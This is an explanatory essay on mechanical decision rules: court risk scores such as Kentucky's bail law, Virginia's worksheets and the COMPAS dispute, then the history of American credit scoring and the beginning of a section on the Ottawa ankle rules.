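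By then many people wanted to abolish parole for other reasons. Reviews of prison programmes in the 1970s had damaged confidence in rehabilitation, liberals objected to unequal sentences, and conservatives objected to early release. In the late 1970s Illinois replaced release by its parole board with fixed sentences, so its score lost its main use. Congress followed with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onwards. The Parole Commission continued to handle older cases.

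Under the Act, a new sentencing commission wrote guidelines in the form of another grid. One axis measured the seriousness of the offence and the other the defendant's criminal history. Judges who sentenced outside the grid's range had to give reasons.

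## Risk scores in American courts since 2011

Risk scores have outlasted the parole boards that first used them. State legislatures have brought them into courts, where judges consult them when deciding whom to jail before trial and whom to imprison after conviction. Most are still sums of points, like the Salient Factor Score. The federal parole board imposed that score on examiners it employed, but judges are independent officials, and legislatures have almost always left the final decision to them.

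### Kentucky's bail law

Bail is money that a defendant deposits to go free before trial and loses by failing to return to court. Kentucky judges had seen risk scores before 2011, but without recommendations. A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the score when deciding bail. Release without money bail became the presumption for defendants with low or moderate scores, who were the majority, and a judge who refused it had to give reasons.

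In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson compared decisions in more than a million cases from before and after the change. In the first months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept's account of the study (2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the reporter.

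The share of people released before trial rose much less, presumably because many of those spared money bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased. Supporters of risk scores had hoped for more releases without more misconduct, which requires judges to get better at choosing whom to release. The Kentucky results look more like judges becoming slightly more lenient for a while.

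Rural judges in Kentucky changed their practice more than urban ones. Because rural defendants there are mostly white, white defendants statewide gained more from the law, but the racial difference disappeared once Stevenson accounted for regional trends. The outcome still depended on where the police had arrested someone, although a presumptive rule was supposed to make decisions more uniform.

Part of the law's early effect may have had little to do with new information about defendants. Kentucky judges already had risk scores before June 2011, when they began to receive recommendations as well, for cases below a cut-off. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%, even though judges had learned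 nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges by giving them something else to blame. Judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so the blame they fear comes mostly from voters and newspapers.

### Virginia's sentencing worksheets

Virginia's score grew out of a 1994 reform that abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the state aimed to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a score to select them. From July 2002, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet for eligible people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences. If the total fell below the cut-off, a box was ticked on the cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment.

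A judge who sentenced outside Virginia's ordinary guidelines had to explain why in writing. But a ticked box recommending diversion only widened the range of acceptable sentences, so a judge could ignore it without explanation. Judges complied with the guidelines in about 80% of cases, roughly the same rate as federal parole examiners with their grid. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that judges followed the recommendation for diversion only 44% of the time.

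The score influenced judges. Stevenson and Doleac found that nonviolent defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than very similar defendants just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But they found no change in the overall use of prison and jail when they compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after courts adopted the score. Judges seem to have treated a score above the cut-off as a warning and become harsher with those defendants.

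Crime did not detectably fall, though sending riskier people to prison in place of safer ones should at least have reduced it. In the main analysis, new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, and other measures showed no robust decline.

Age explains much of this disappointing result. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the 9 points for having been to prison or jail as an adult five or more times. Judges have traditionally considered youth a reason for mercy, and they were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. They also favoured women and the unemployed. In the higher-risk group, they were about three percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white ones.

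The judges probably departed from the score out of mercy, rather than because they had spotted something about these defendants' risk that the worksheet missed. The researchers built their own risk measure from a wider set of court data and found no relation between it and the judges' departures. We therefore can't simply count the overrides as mistakes, since preventing crime is only one purpose of a sentence.

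The 2019 simulations suggest that full compliance with a binding rule would have raised young defendants' likelihood of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, compared with the actual rise of 4 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

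Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the top of the recommended range. Sentences for rape nevertheless fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have reoffended. A low score gave them a second opinion to point to, which is the same mechanism as in Kentucky. The researchers offer this only as the explanation that fits best, and the sex offender sample was small.

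Judges used the nonviolent score less over time. In a statewide survey, only half said they always or almost always considered it, and one judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." *Judging Risk*, by the legal scholars Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, describes similarly uneven use across the state. Judges faced no real penalty for ignoring the score, and Stevenson and Doleac doubt that a reform can be achieved through scores without such a penalty.

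### Whether overrides improve on the score

Judges' overrides are easier to evaluate in bail than in sentencing, because the law usually limits bail judges to considering whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw both a score and a recommendation. Between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

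A judge might override simply because they are more willing to take risks, so the researchers held the release rate fixed. They compared a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, with a rule that released the 80 with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if free, so the researchers estimated it from similar defendants whose cases had gone, more or less at random, to more lenient judges.

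Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Ninety per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. The judges who did better had similar politics and experience to their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, none of which the algorithm counted.

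The weaker judges were also easily swayed by unrelated cases. After they heard that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate was up to 12 percentage points lower for several working days. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had warned that striking cases have this effect.

These results support a binding rule for most judges and discretion for a few, but a court would have to identify those few in advance. It can't do this reliably from their résumés. Measuring judges' records takes years of data, and few judges would welcome it.

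Public pressure doesn't seem to improve how judges use risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova et al., 2024) reports that just before competitive partisan elections, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Judges appear to rely on a score when it protects them politically, whether the safer choice for them is to release or to detain.

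### The COMPAS dispute

The most famous attack on a court risk score came from journalists. COMPAS is a commercial product of a company then called Northpointe. It rates defendants from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk":

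| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the two kinds of error. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated higher-risk, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black reoffenders to have been rated low-risk.

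Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone. It pointed out that 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated higher-risk went on to reoffend, so a judge would have no reason to read the rating differently by race. ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the score's customers, and that the score looked very different to people wrongly classified as future criminals.

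Both sides had calculated correctly. The conflict arose because black and white defendants had different base rates of reoffending. In these data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

Even if COMPAS had the same figures for white defendants as for black defendants on two measures, it would still rate a larger share of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk. For black defendants, the score misses 28% of reoffenders, and 63% of the people it rates higher risk reoffend. With the same figures for white defendants, it would catch about 696 of the 966 white reoffenders. For those 696 to make up 63% of the white defendants rated higher risk, that group would have to contain about 1,105 people, of whom 409 did not reoffend. They would be 27% of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45% for black defendants.

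We could instead make the error rates match. If the score also wrongly rated 45% of white non-reoffenders as higher risk, that would be 667 people. Adding the 696 reoffenders it correctly rated higher risk gives 1,363 white defendants, only 51% of whom would reoffend. A higher-risk rating would then mean a 63% chance of reoffending for a black defendant and a 51% chance for a white one, which fails Northpointe's test.

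Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *V* the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders the score misses. Then

share of non-reoffenders rated higher = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × (1 − *m*)

If *V* and *m* are equal across two groups but *p* differs, the left-hand side must differ too, and moving the cut-off can't solve this. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores with any number of levels. All of its fairness conditions can be met only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can be approximately met only if one of those is approximately true.

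The theorem doesn't show that COMPAS was fair, because it takes the base rates as given. Those rates came from criminal charges, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect the unequal policing that Harcourt described. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error in ProPublica's data inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it had little effect on the error rates at the centre of the dispute.

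### State v. Loomis

Northpointe did not publish the formula for its COMPAS risk scores. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, received a six-year prison term after a sentencing report that included a high COMPAS score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued that the formula's secrecy violated his right to due process because he could not examine how the software had weighed his answers.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required sentencing reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised doubts about how it classifies minority offenders.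 The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The warnings probably do not help much, because a judge who learns that a score may be too high for some defendants, but not by how much, can only guess at a correction. *Loomis* had a more lasting effect by allowing advisory scores at sentencing in Wisconsin and ruling out binding ones. Judges made this rule, and it protected their own discretion.

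### Whether countable errors cause the scandal

Although the COMPAS formula was secret, ProPublica could calculate the tool's error rates because COMPAS had rated thousands of people on a single scale and Florida's strong open-records laws made the scores and outcomes available. Nobody could have calculated the same error rates for Broward County's judges, because they don't write down a probability before each decision.

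Judges would not necessarily look better than risk scores if their errors were measured too. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their fairness theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, and Virginia judges sentenced black and white defendants differently even without a score. Researchers can sometimes measure judges' errors, but Angelova and colleagues needed years of data and new statistical methods to do so, and their study names neither the city nor the judges.

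Judges face scandals, usually over one lenient decision. Voters recalled a California judge, Aaron Persky, after he gave a Stanford student six months in jail for sexual assault. A judge who needlessly jails a hundred people runs little risk of this, since none of them can prove that they would have behaved if released. A risk score leaves a record of each person it rates too high, so written rules expose a type of error that discretion hides. This is an argument for them, even if it also makes them easier to attack.

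Critics answer that the tools deserved the attack, and much of their evidence is unrelated to the impossibility theorem. COMPAS ranked a random pair of defendants correctly only about 64% of the time, below the 70% that Northpointe described as satisfactory. Among defendants rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Other researchers found that a rule using only two facts was as accurate as COMPAS, which drew on 137 questions. Two psychologists who reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the tool's developers.

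The Public Safety Assessment is a bail score that a foundation developed in the 2010s. It has nine factors and a published formula, and it ignores employment and education, yet it attracted many of the same objections as COMPAS. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted such scores for years, withdrew its support because they relied on data shaped by unequal policing. Fixing the secrecy and poor design peculiar to COMPAS would therefore not have ended the controversy, though the fact that a score's errors can be counted doesn't explain away the criticism of COMPAS.

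### California's vote and later changes

In 2018 California passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. Low-risk defendants would generally be released before trial, and judges would decide whether to release the riskiest. The bail industry, which stood to lose its business in the state, collected enough signatures to force a referendum on the law. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25.

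Human Rights Watch and the head of the state's NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sided with the industry even though they wanted to end cash bail. They feared that scores would keep poor and black defendants in jail while appearing scientific. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought about scores, because a single question covered both scores and the end of cash bail.

Alaska went further than California. Starting in January 2018, a 2016 reform required judges to release many low-scoring defendants. The score did not count convictions in other states, and judges bound by it could not act on them, though they were a clear case of Meehl's broken leg. Public anger about crime was growing, and within months the legislature gave judges back much of their discretion. In 2019 it repealed most of the reform.

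Most states kept using risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used them at sentencing in 2019, and at least seven more where some counties did. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained* reported at about the same time that nearly every state used risk assessment somewhere in its criminal justice system. Some legislatures responded to the criticism by regulating the tools. Idaho passed a law in 2019 requiring bail scores to be open to public inspection. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023 and allows judges to consult a score, but not to jail someone before trial because of the score alone.

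Risk scores have come closest to being binding where they control who gets a benefit, such as earlier release. Kentucky's courts let pretrial officers release some low-scoring people charged with minor nonviolent offences before they see a judge. Under the federal First Step Act of 2018, prisoners can earn time credits for taking part in programmes, but they normally need a minimum or low risk score to use those credits to leave prison earlier. NPR reported in 2022 that the federal tool had put about 14,000 prisoners in the wrong risk category. The Justice Department revised the tool and kept using it.

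## Credit scoring in American lending

American lenders accepted mechanical decision rules more fully than parole boards or judges did. Fishelson-Holstine (2004) reports in *The Role of Credit Scoring in Increasing Homeownership for Underserved Populations* that by the end of the 1970s, 60% of the largest banks and 70% of finance companies used credit scores for at least some loans. Adoption was slow. Researchers had known how to score borrowers since 1941, and Fair Isaac, where Fishelson-Holstine later became a vice-president, had sold scorecards since 1958.

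### How loan officers decided

Before credit scoring, stores and banks employed credit managers to decide who could borrow. The historian Josh Lauer explains in Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022) that part of their job was to guess whether an applicant was organised, mature and responsible. A manager could refuse someone who seemed to drink too much, and some managers refused people because of their race or sex.

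Lenders also had rules of thumb. In the 1950s the president of a retail credit association suggested a second look at anyone whose monthly payments would exceed 25% of income. A finance company executive wanted a third of a car's price as a down payment and the rest within 24 months. Both examples come from *What Lenders See* (Poon 2012), a history of Fair Isaac based partly on interviews with its former staff.

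Credit scoring replaced some human judgement, but it also replaced cruder mechanical rules. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) calls these rules "hurdles", because an applicant who failed one might be rejected before anyone read the rest of the form. A score instead lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another.

In 1941, David Durand, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, published the first large statistical study of how to tell good loans from bad ones. He collected records of about 7,200 loans of both kinds from 37 lenders and applied discriminant analysis, a method the statistician R. A. Fisher had recently devised. It finds the weights that separate the total scores of the two groups as much as possible, relative to the spread within each group. One of Durand's formulas gave 0.45 points for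 a bank account, 0.059 for each year in the current job up to ten years, and 0.40 for being a woman.

Durand's sample included only loans that lenders had approved, so it could not show how refused applicants would have repaid. Bail researchers face the same gap with jailed defendants. To fill this gap, Fair Isaac later estimated how refused applicants would have repaid and added the estimates to its data.

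### Who refused the scorecard and who bought it

William Fair and Earl Isaac left the Stanford Research Institute in 1956 to apply mathematics to business problems. They wrote to fifty of the country's largest lenders, offering to calculate the odds that an applicant would repay. Only a St. Louis subsidiary of American Investment, the fourth-largest finance company, answered. It had its first scorecards by 1958, and by 1969 the parent company's 800 offices were using seven regional versions.

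According to Poon, the lenders who ignored the letter had sensible reasons. State laws capped the interest on small loans, and handling costs consumed much of the income. Bad debts were a minor expense by comparison. National City Bank of New York lost about 0.3% of its average consumer loan balances in 1953. Fishelson-Holstine writes that the first scorecards reduced late payment by as much as 20% to 30%. If a bank with National City's loss rate had cut its losses by a quarter, it would have saved about $750 a year on each million dollars of loans, while a scorecard cost about $32,000 in 1976.

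American Investment had much more to gain. Its president told *The New York Times* in 1961 that its written-off loans came to slightly less than its net profit of $7.1 million. Cutting those losses by a quarter would have saved well over a million dollars a year. The first buyer was therefore a lender with large losses from bad debts, so it is hard to attribute the other 49 lenders' silence to a dislike of formulas.

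Fair Isaac built each scorecard from a single lender's closed accounts. Its staff photographed paper files in branch offices, and women working at home in California coded the handwritten entries, at first for as little as seven cents a file. The women often had to interpret what a clerk meant, so some human judgement went into the data, as it had when prison staff in Illinois sorted men into social types.

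### A scorecard and its cut-off

In 1977 Fair Isaac printed a sample card for its customers, which Poon reproduces. The last column below adds a hypothetical applicant.

| Item | Fewest points | Most points | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 30 | 52 | 8 years: 38 |
| Finance company loans | 0 | 22 | none: 22 |
| Department store accounts | 10 | 26 | one: 15 |
| Years at address | 30 | 42 | 2 years: 30 |
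| Bank account | 10 | 34 | chequing only: 28 |
| Total income | 30 | 59 | $800: 47 |
| **Subtotal from the form** | **110** | **235** | **180** |
| Worst rating in credit report | −40 | 16 | nothing adverse: 16 |
| Recent requests for the report | −10 | 10 | one: 10 |
| **Total** | **60** | **261** | **206** |

To choose a cut-off, the lender needs to know what the two possible mistakes cost. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant defaults, *G* the gain on a good loan and *L* the loss on a bad one. Lending earns (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average, and refusing earns nothing. Lending therefore pays when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which rearranges to

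*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose a good loan earns $50 and a bad one loses $500. The lender breaks even when the chance of default is 50/550, or 9.1%, which means ten good loans for every bad one. Fair Isaac usually scaled its cards so that 20 extra points doubled the odds of repayment, and on one scale from the 1970s the band with odds of ten to one began at 200. If the sample card used that scale, the cut-off would be 200 and the applicant would get the loan. One adverse mark in the credit report would reduce the total to 177, and the lender would refuse the loan.

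The cut-off depends on the lender's finances as well as the applicant's record. If a bad loan cost $1,000, the lender would need odds of twenty to one. The cut-off would rise to 220, and the lender would refuse the same applicant even with a clean report.

Lending suits a mechanical rule unusually well because both errors can be measured in dollars, whereas a parole board has no agreed way to weigh a new crime against an unnecessary year in prison. But *G* and *L* measure only the lender's gains and losses, so the formula leaves out the harm to someone who would have repaid but could not get a loan.

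The card's layout also helped Fair Isaac sell it. A credit report cost about $1.25, and even a perfect one added only 26 points. With a cut-off of 200, a clerk could refuse anyone with a subtotal below 174 without buying a report. Poon argues that lenders found this saving easier to grasp than a reduction in defaults, because few knew their own costs well enough to work out what fewer defaults were worth. Fair Isaac also advised lenders to keep the points secret, in case applicants changed their answers to suit the card.

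### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex or marital status, and amendments in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. Fair Isaac's customers opposed parts of the amendments. The retailer Montgomery Ward, which used 26 regional scorecards, told Congress that no single fact could make its system reject anyone, and that the system assigned points to each fact based on how well it separated good accounts from bad.

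When asked at a Senate hearing in 1979 whether lenders should be free to consider race if it predicted repayment, Fair said yes. He gave the same answer for religion, sex, age, marital status and ethnic origin. He argued that if politicians wanted lenders to favour a group, they should say so openly and set a figure that everyone could check.

Congress had reason not to let statistical results alone determine which facts about applicants lenders could score. A federal official testified that a large finance company had given applicants different points by race. Poon identifies the company as Household Finance. The company replied that the scorecard was an experiment it had dropped in 1970. Fair Isaac had built two scorecards for Household, one with race and one without, and found that they gave the same results. That was a good commercial argument for leaving race out, but it didn't show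 that Household had treated applicants fairly. Both scorecards were built from data on borrowers Household had already accepted, and its staff may have demanded more of black applicants than of white ones.

The Federal Reserve's detailed rules, known as Regulation B, allow a lender to award points for age only if its scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Even then, the lender may not count old age against an applicant. It must build the system from real samples of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, use accepted statistical methods and recheck the results periodically. This gave scoring a recognised but limited place in the law. According to BankersOnline's *What's The Score On Credit Scoring*, a 1996 compliance guide, a score that ignores age need not pass the test at all. The rules treat such a score like a person's judgement.

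### Consistency as a defence

Lawsuits gave lenders a stronger reason to adopt scores. Congress expected courts to borrow the "effects test" from employment law. Under that test, a practice that excludes members of a protected group much more often than other people can be illegal even if nobody intended that result, unless it serves a real business need that a less harmful practice could not serve as well. A lender with a scorecard could defend it with default rates for each item on the card, while a lender that relied on loan officers had to defend thousands of individual judgments.

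In 1976 the American Bankers Association's magazine told banks that had many consumer loans but did not use credit scoring that "you had better start doing so – fast, and well". Robert Sanderson, an early Fair Isaac employee, told Poon that the Act turned out to benefit the company because it pushed reluctant lenders towards a method they could use to prove they were consistent.

Applying the same rule to every applicant gives a lender a good defense against a charge of disparate treatment, which means treating similar applicants differently because of race or another protected trait. It is a weaker defense against a charge of disparate impact, because the same rule can still exclude far more of one group. Default statistics help the lender answer a disparate impact charge only if they show that the rule is needed.

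A 1999 discrimination case showed the danger of overriding credit scores. Deposit Guaranty Bank, which settled the case with the Justice Department, had a scoring system but let its loan officers override it freely. In Community Investments' *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), a lawyer for the American Bankers Association attributes the violations to the overrides, not the model. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* (2002) tells banks to document and explain every override, and Fishelson-Holstine reports that government examiners regard a large number of overrides as a warning sign.

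Most consumer credit scores are presumptive, meaning that a loan officer may override them, but the risk of lawsuits makes them closer to binding. An override creates evidence against the bank, whereas Virginia's judges could ignore a score without fear of being sued.

### Reasons for refusal

The law also requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, and a statement that the score was too low is not specific enough. A points card makes this fairly easy, because the lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with those of a typical successful applicant and report the largest shortfalls. By 2003 Fair Isaac's products supplied up to four reasons, in order of importance.

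These explanations made scores easier to understand and to attack. Poon traces the 1979 hearing to one of them, a reason for refusal, worded by Fair Isaac, that caused offence. That explanation led to a bill against "credit card redlining", the practice of counting an applicant's neighbourhood against them. A loan officer who avoided the same neighbourhoods would not have left a written reason that critics could quote.

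An accurate explanation can also seem absurd. In 1995 Lawrence Lindsey, a governor of the Federal Reserve, applied for a Toys "R" Us store card and was refused. The stated reason was that too many companies had asked for his credit report. Frequent requests are often a sign that someone is short of money and looking for credit, which is why the sample scorecard takes off 10 points for four or more. They meant little for a senior official with a secure salary.

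Any loan officer would have spotted the mistake, which was almost as obvious as the broken leg in Meehl's example. The embarrassment did not slow the spread of scoring. The store lost only the small profit on one account, and paying people to review every refusal would probably cost more than the good customers they recovered were worth.

### The bureau score and the mortgage agencies

Early scorecards did not transfer well from one lender to another because they described how customers had repaid under one company's terms and collection methods. Republic Bank of Dallas found that its credit card scorecard could not separate good customers from bad even on another of its own credit products.

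In 1989 Fair Isaac released a general-purpose score, soon called the FICO score, that used only the files of the national credit bureaus, which collect payment records from lenders across the country. A lender could buy a score for someone it had never dealt with, and a small lender could use scoring without the thousands of old loans needed to build its own scorecard. The general score ranks borrowers by risk, but a given score does not correspond to a fixed chance of default, which varies between lenders and over time. In the mortgage crisis after 2007, borrowers defaulted much more often than earlier borrowers with the same scores, so cut-offs based on the old rates were out of date, as the parole tables in Illinois had been.

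Mortgage lenders held out against credit scoring the longest, until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac led them to change in the mid-1990s. These two companies, chartered by Congress, buy mortgages from lenders and sell investors securities backed by them. In 1995 both recommended the FICO score. A lender that hoped to sell them its loans could hardly ignore the recommendation, and by 2004 Fair Isaac estimated that its score was used in more than 75% of new American mortgages.

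The two agencies wanted a score because, unlike local lenders, they never met the borrowers. Neither did the insurers and investors who took on part of the risk. A distant buyer could make little use of an underwriter's good opinion of a family, but the agencies, insurers and investors could all read the same three-digit number.

The credit score was only one factor in mortgage applications. Freddie Mac's automated system, launched in 1995, combined credit history with the value of the property and the borrower's ability to pay. Riskier loans required more documents or a higher fee, but Freddie Mac insisted that it did not turn anyone down. Lenders still decided whom to reject, though they knew which loans they could easily sell.

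### Accuracy, race and the advocates' case

In 2003 Congress asked the Federal Reserve to study how credit scoring had affected the availability of credit and particular groups. The Board matched about 300,000 credit records with demographic information and reported in 2007 that scores predicted default well, both overall and within each major racial group. But on a scale where 50 was the middle of the population, white borrowers averaged 54, Hispanic borrowers 38 and black borrowers 26. Age, income and neighbourhood explained only part of the gap.

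Black borrowers defaulted somewhat more often than white borrowers with the same score, so the scores did not, on average, overstate the risk of lending to Black borrowers. The Federal Reserve Board also found that the information in credit records did not serve as a stand-in for race. These findings are strong evidence about accuracy, but they don't settle whether the results were fair, because groups with different default rates will have different error rates under almost any score.

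In *Community Investments*, Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, argued against credit scoring with a deliberately extreme example. In it, 100,000 people apply for mortgages, 10,000 of them from minorities, and 3,000 of the applicants will default. The lender refuses everyone who scores below 620, a group that contains all 3,000 future defaulters and 27,000 people who would repay.

| | Minority applicants | White applicants |
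|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Scored below 620 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Of these, would default | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, would repay | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Share of all applicants refused although they would repay | 90% | 20% |

Bradford asked whether the law should allow a cut-off when most of the people below it would repay. If a lender gains $50 on each repaid loan and loses $500 on each default, accepting applicants with a 50% chance of default would lose it an average of $225 per loan, which no business would do voluntarily. But with the same figures, "business necessity" can justify refusing nine reliable people to avoid one who isn't. Whether a society should accept that ratio can't be decided by statistics.

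Advocates raised objections that better data could answer. Bradford noted that scores predicted default in the first 6 to 18 months, although most mortgage failures come later, often after a divorce or job loss. BankersOnline reported concern that scorecards perpetuate old discrimination because lenders build them from their own past approvals and denials. Advocacy groups later sued Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to limit the use of scores.

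### Changes to the rules in 2025

In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0, a rival score owned by the three national credit bureaus, in place of the older FICO score. In November Fannie Mae dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans that pass through its automated system, and relied instead on that system's analysis of risk. This change replaced one mechanical rule with a more complicated one that outsiders find harder to check, and it did not restore any discretion to loan officers.

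The same month, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, now responsible for Regulation B, proposed removing the regulation's effects test. That would weaken the main legal argument against scores that exclude a larger share of one group than another. Disparate treatment would remain banned, and consistent scoring would still help lenders defend against claims of it. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, which has its own version of the effects test.

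### Law, cost and the standing of the clerks

The timing suggests that cost and volume mattered to lenders before the law did. Fair Isaac's history, quoted by Poon, dates the change in lenders' attitudes to about 1972, two years before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bank credit cards were spreading and brought in huge numbers of small applications. Lauer told Marketplace that "it just took too long" to have a person vet each one. A score costs a lot to develop, but the Federal Reserve Board notes that applying it to a few million cases costs little more than applying it to a few hundred.

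Mortgages and business loans suggest that anti-discrimination law alone does not explain why lenders adopted credit scoring. The Fair Housing Act banned racial discrimination in home loans in 1968, but mortgage lenders did not adopt scores until more than 25 years later, when the main buyers of their loans asked for them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers business credit, but lenders still judge multimillion-dollar loans individually because each is different and there are few of them. Lenders did adopt scoring for small-business loans, which are more alike. Fair Isaac estimated that scoring reduced the work on a small-business application from between 8 and 12 hours to half an hour.

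The law probably had its greatest effect on lenders who were already close to adopting scores, and on how strictly they applied them afterwards. Cost can explain why a bank buys a scorecard, but fear of a discrimination suit explains much better why it would document every departure from one.

The effect of professional status is harder to separate from that of volume. The people who lost discretion were mostly branch clerks and junior credit staff, who had no licence, no professional body to defend their judgement and no say in buying the scorecards. Executives made that decision and gained from it. Poon describes the scorecard as a tool for controlling distant offices. Headquarters had previously sent out written policies, which each office interpreted in its own way. With scorecards, it could tighten lending everywhere by raising the minimum score. The federal parole board had gained similar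 control over its hearing examiners.

Lenders give repetitive, low-value decisions to junior staff, so low status and high volume nearly always occur together. The officers who handle large business loans have more standing than a store's credit clerk, but they also have fewer and less uniform cases. Evidence from lending alone is not enough to determine whether their standing or the number and variety of their cases protected their discretion.

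## Bedside decision rules in medicine

Emergency doctors adopted a few decision rules, including one for injured ankles, and stopped using others that had done well in trials. Almost all of these rules are advisory. Emergency doctors see the same kinds of case all day, as loan clerks do, yet rules spread less widely in emergency medicine than in consumer credit. This suggests that volume alone does not make institutions adopt rules. Doctors also have licences, professional bodies and a tradition of deciding for themselves, so comparing them with loan clerks helps to separate the effect of volume from that of professional independence, which overlap in lending.

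### The Ottawa ankle rules

In the early 1990s most people who came to an emergency department with a twisted ankle had an X-ray, although fewer than 15% had a fracture. Ian Stiell and colleagues in Ottawa looked for signs that would let a doctor safely skip the X-ray, and published their rules in 1992. When a patient has pain around the ankle, the doctor orders an X-ray if at least one of three things is true:

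1. It hurts when the doctor presses on the bony knob on the outside of the ankle, or on the back edge of the lowest 6 centimetres of the bone above it.
2. It hurts when the doctor presses on the same places on the inside of the ankle.
3. The patient could not take four steps just after the injury and still cannot in the emergency department.

Suppose a woman has twisted her ankle. It is swollen and she limps, but she can walk four steps and pressing on the bone does not hurt, so she goes home without an X-ray. If it had hurt when the doctor pressed the back edge of the bone, she would have had one. A similar check covers the middle of the foot. According to *Traumatic Ankle Injuries in the Emergency Department*, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends that doctors justify their imaging requests with guidelines like these.

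The Ottawa ankle rules are good at ruling fractures out and poor at identifying them. *Accuracy of Ottawa ankle rules to exclude fractures of the ankle* (Bachmann, Kolb and colleagues, 2003) pooled 27 studies of 15,581 patients and found that the rules missed 47 fractures. Sensitivity, the share of fractures that a rule catches, ranged from 96.4% to 99.6% across groups of studies. Specificity, the share of patients without a fracture whom the rule clears, was typically between 26% and 48%.

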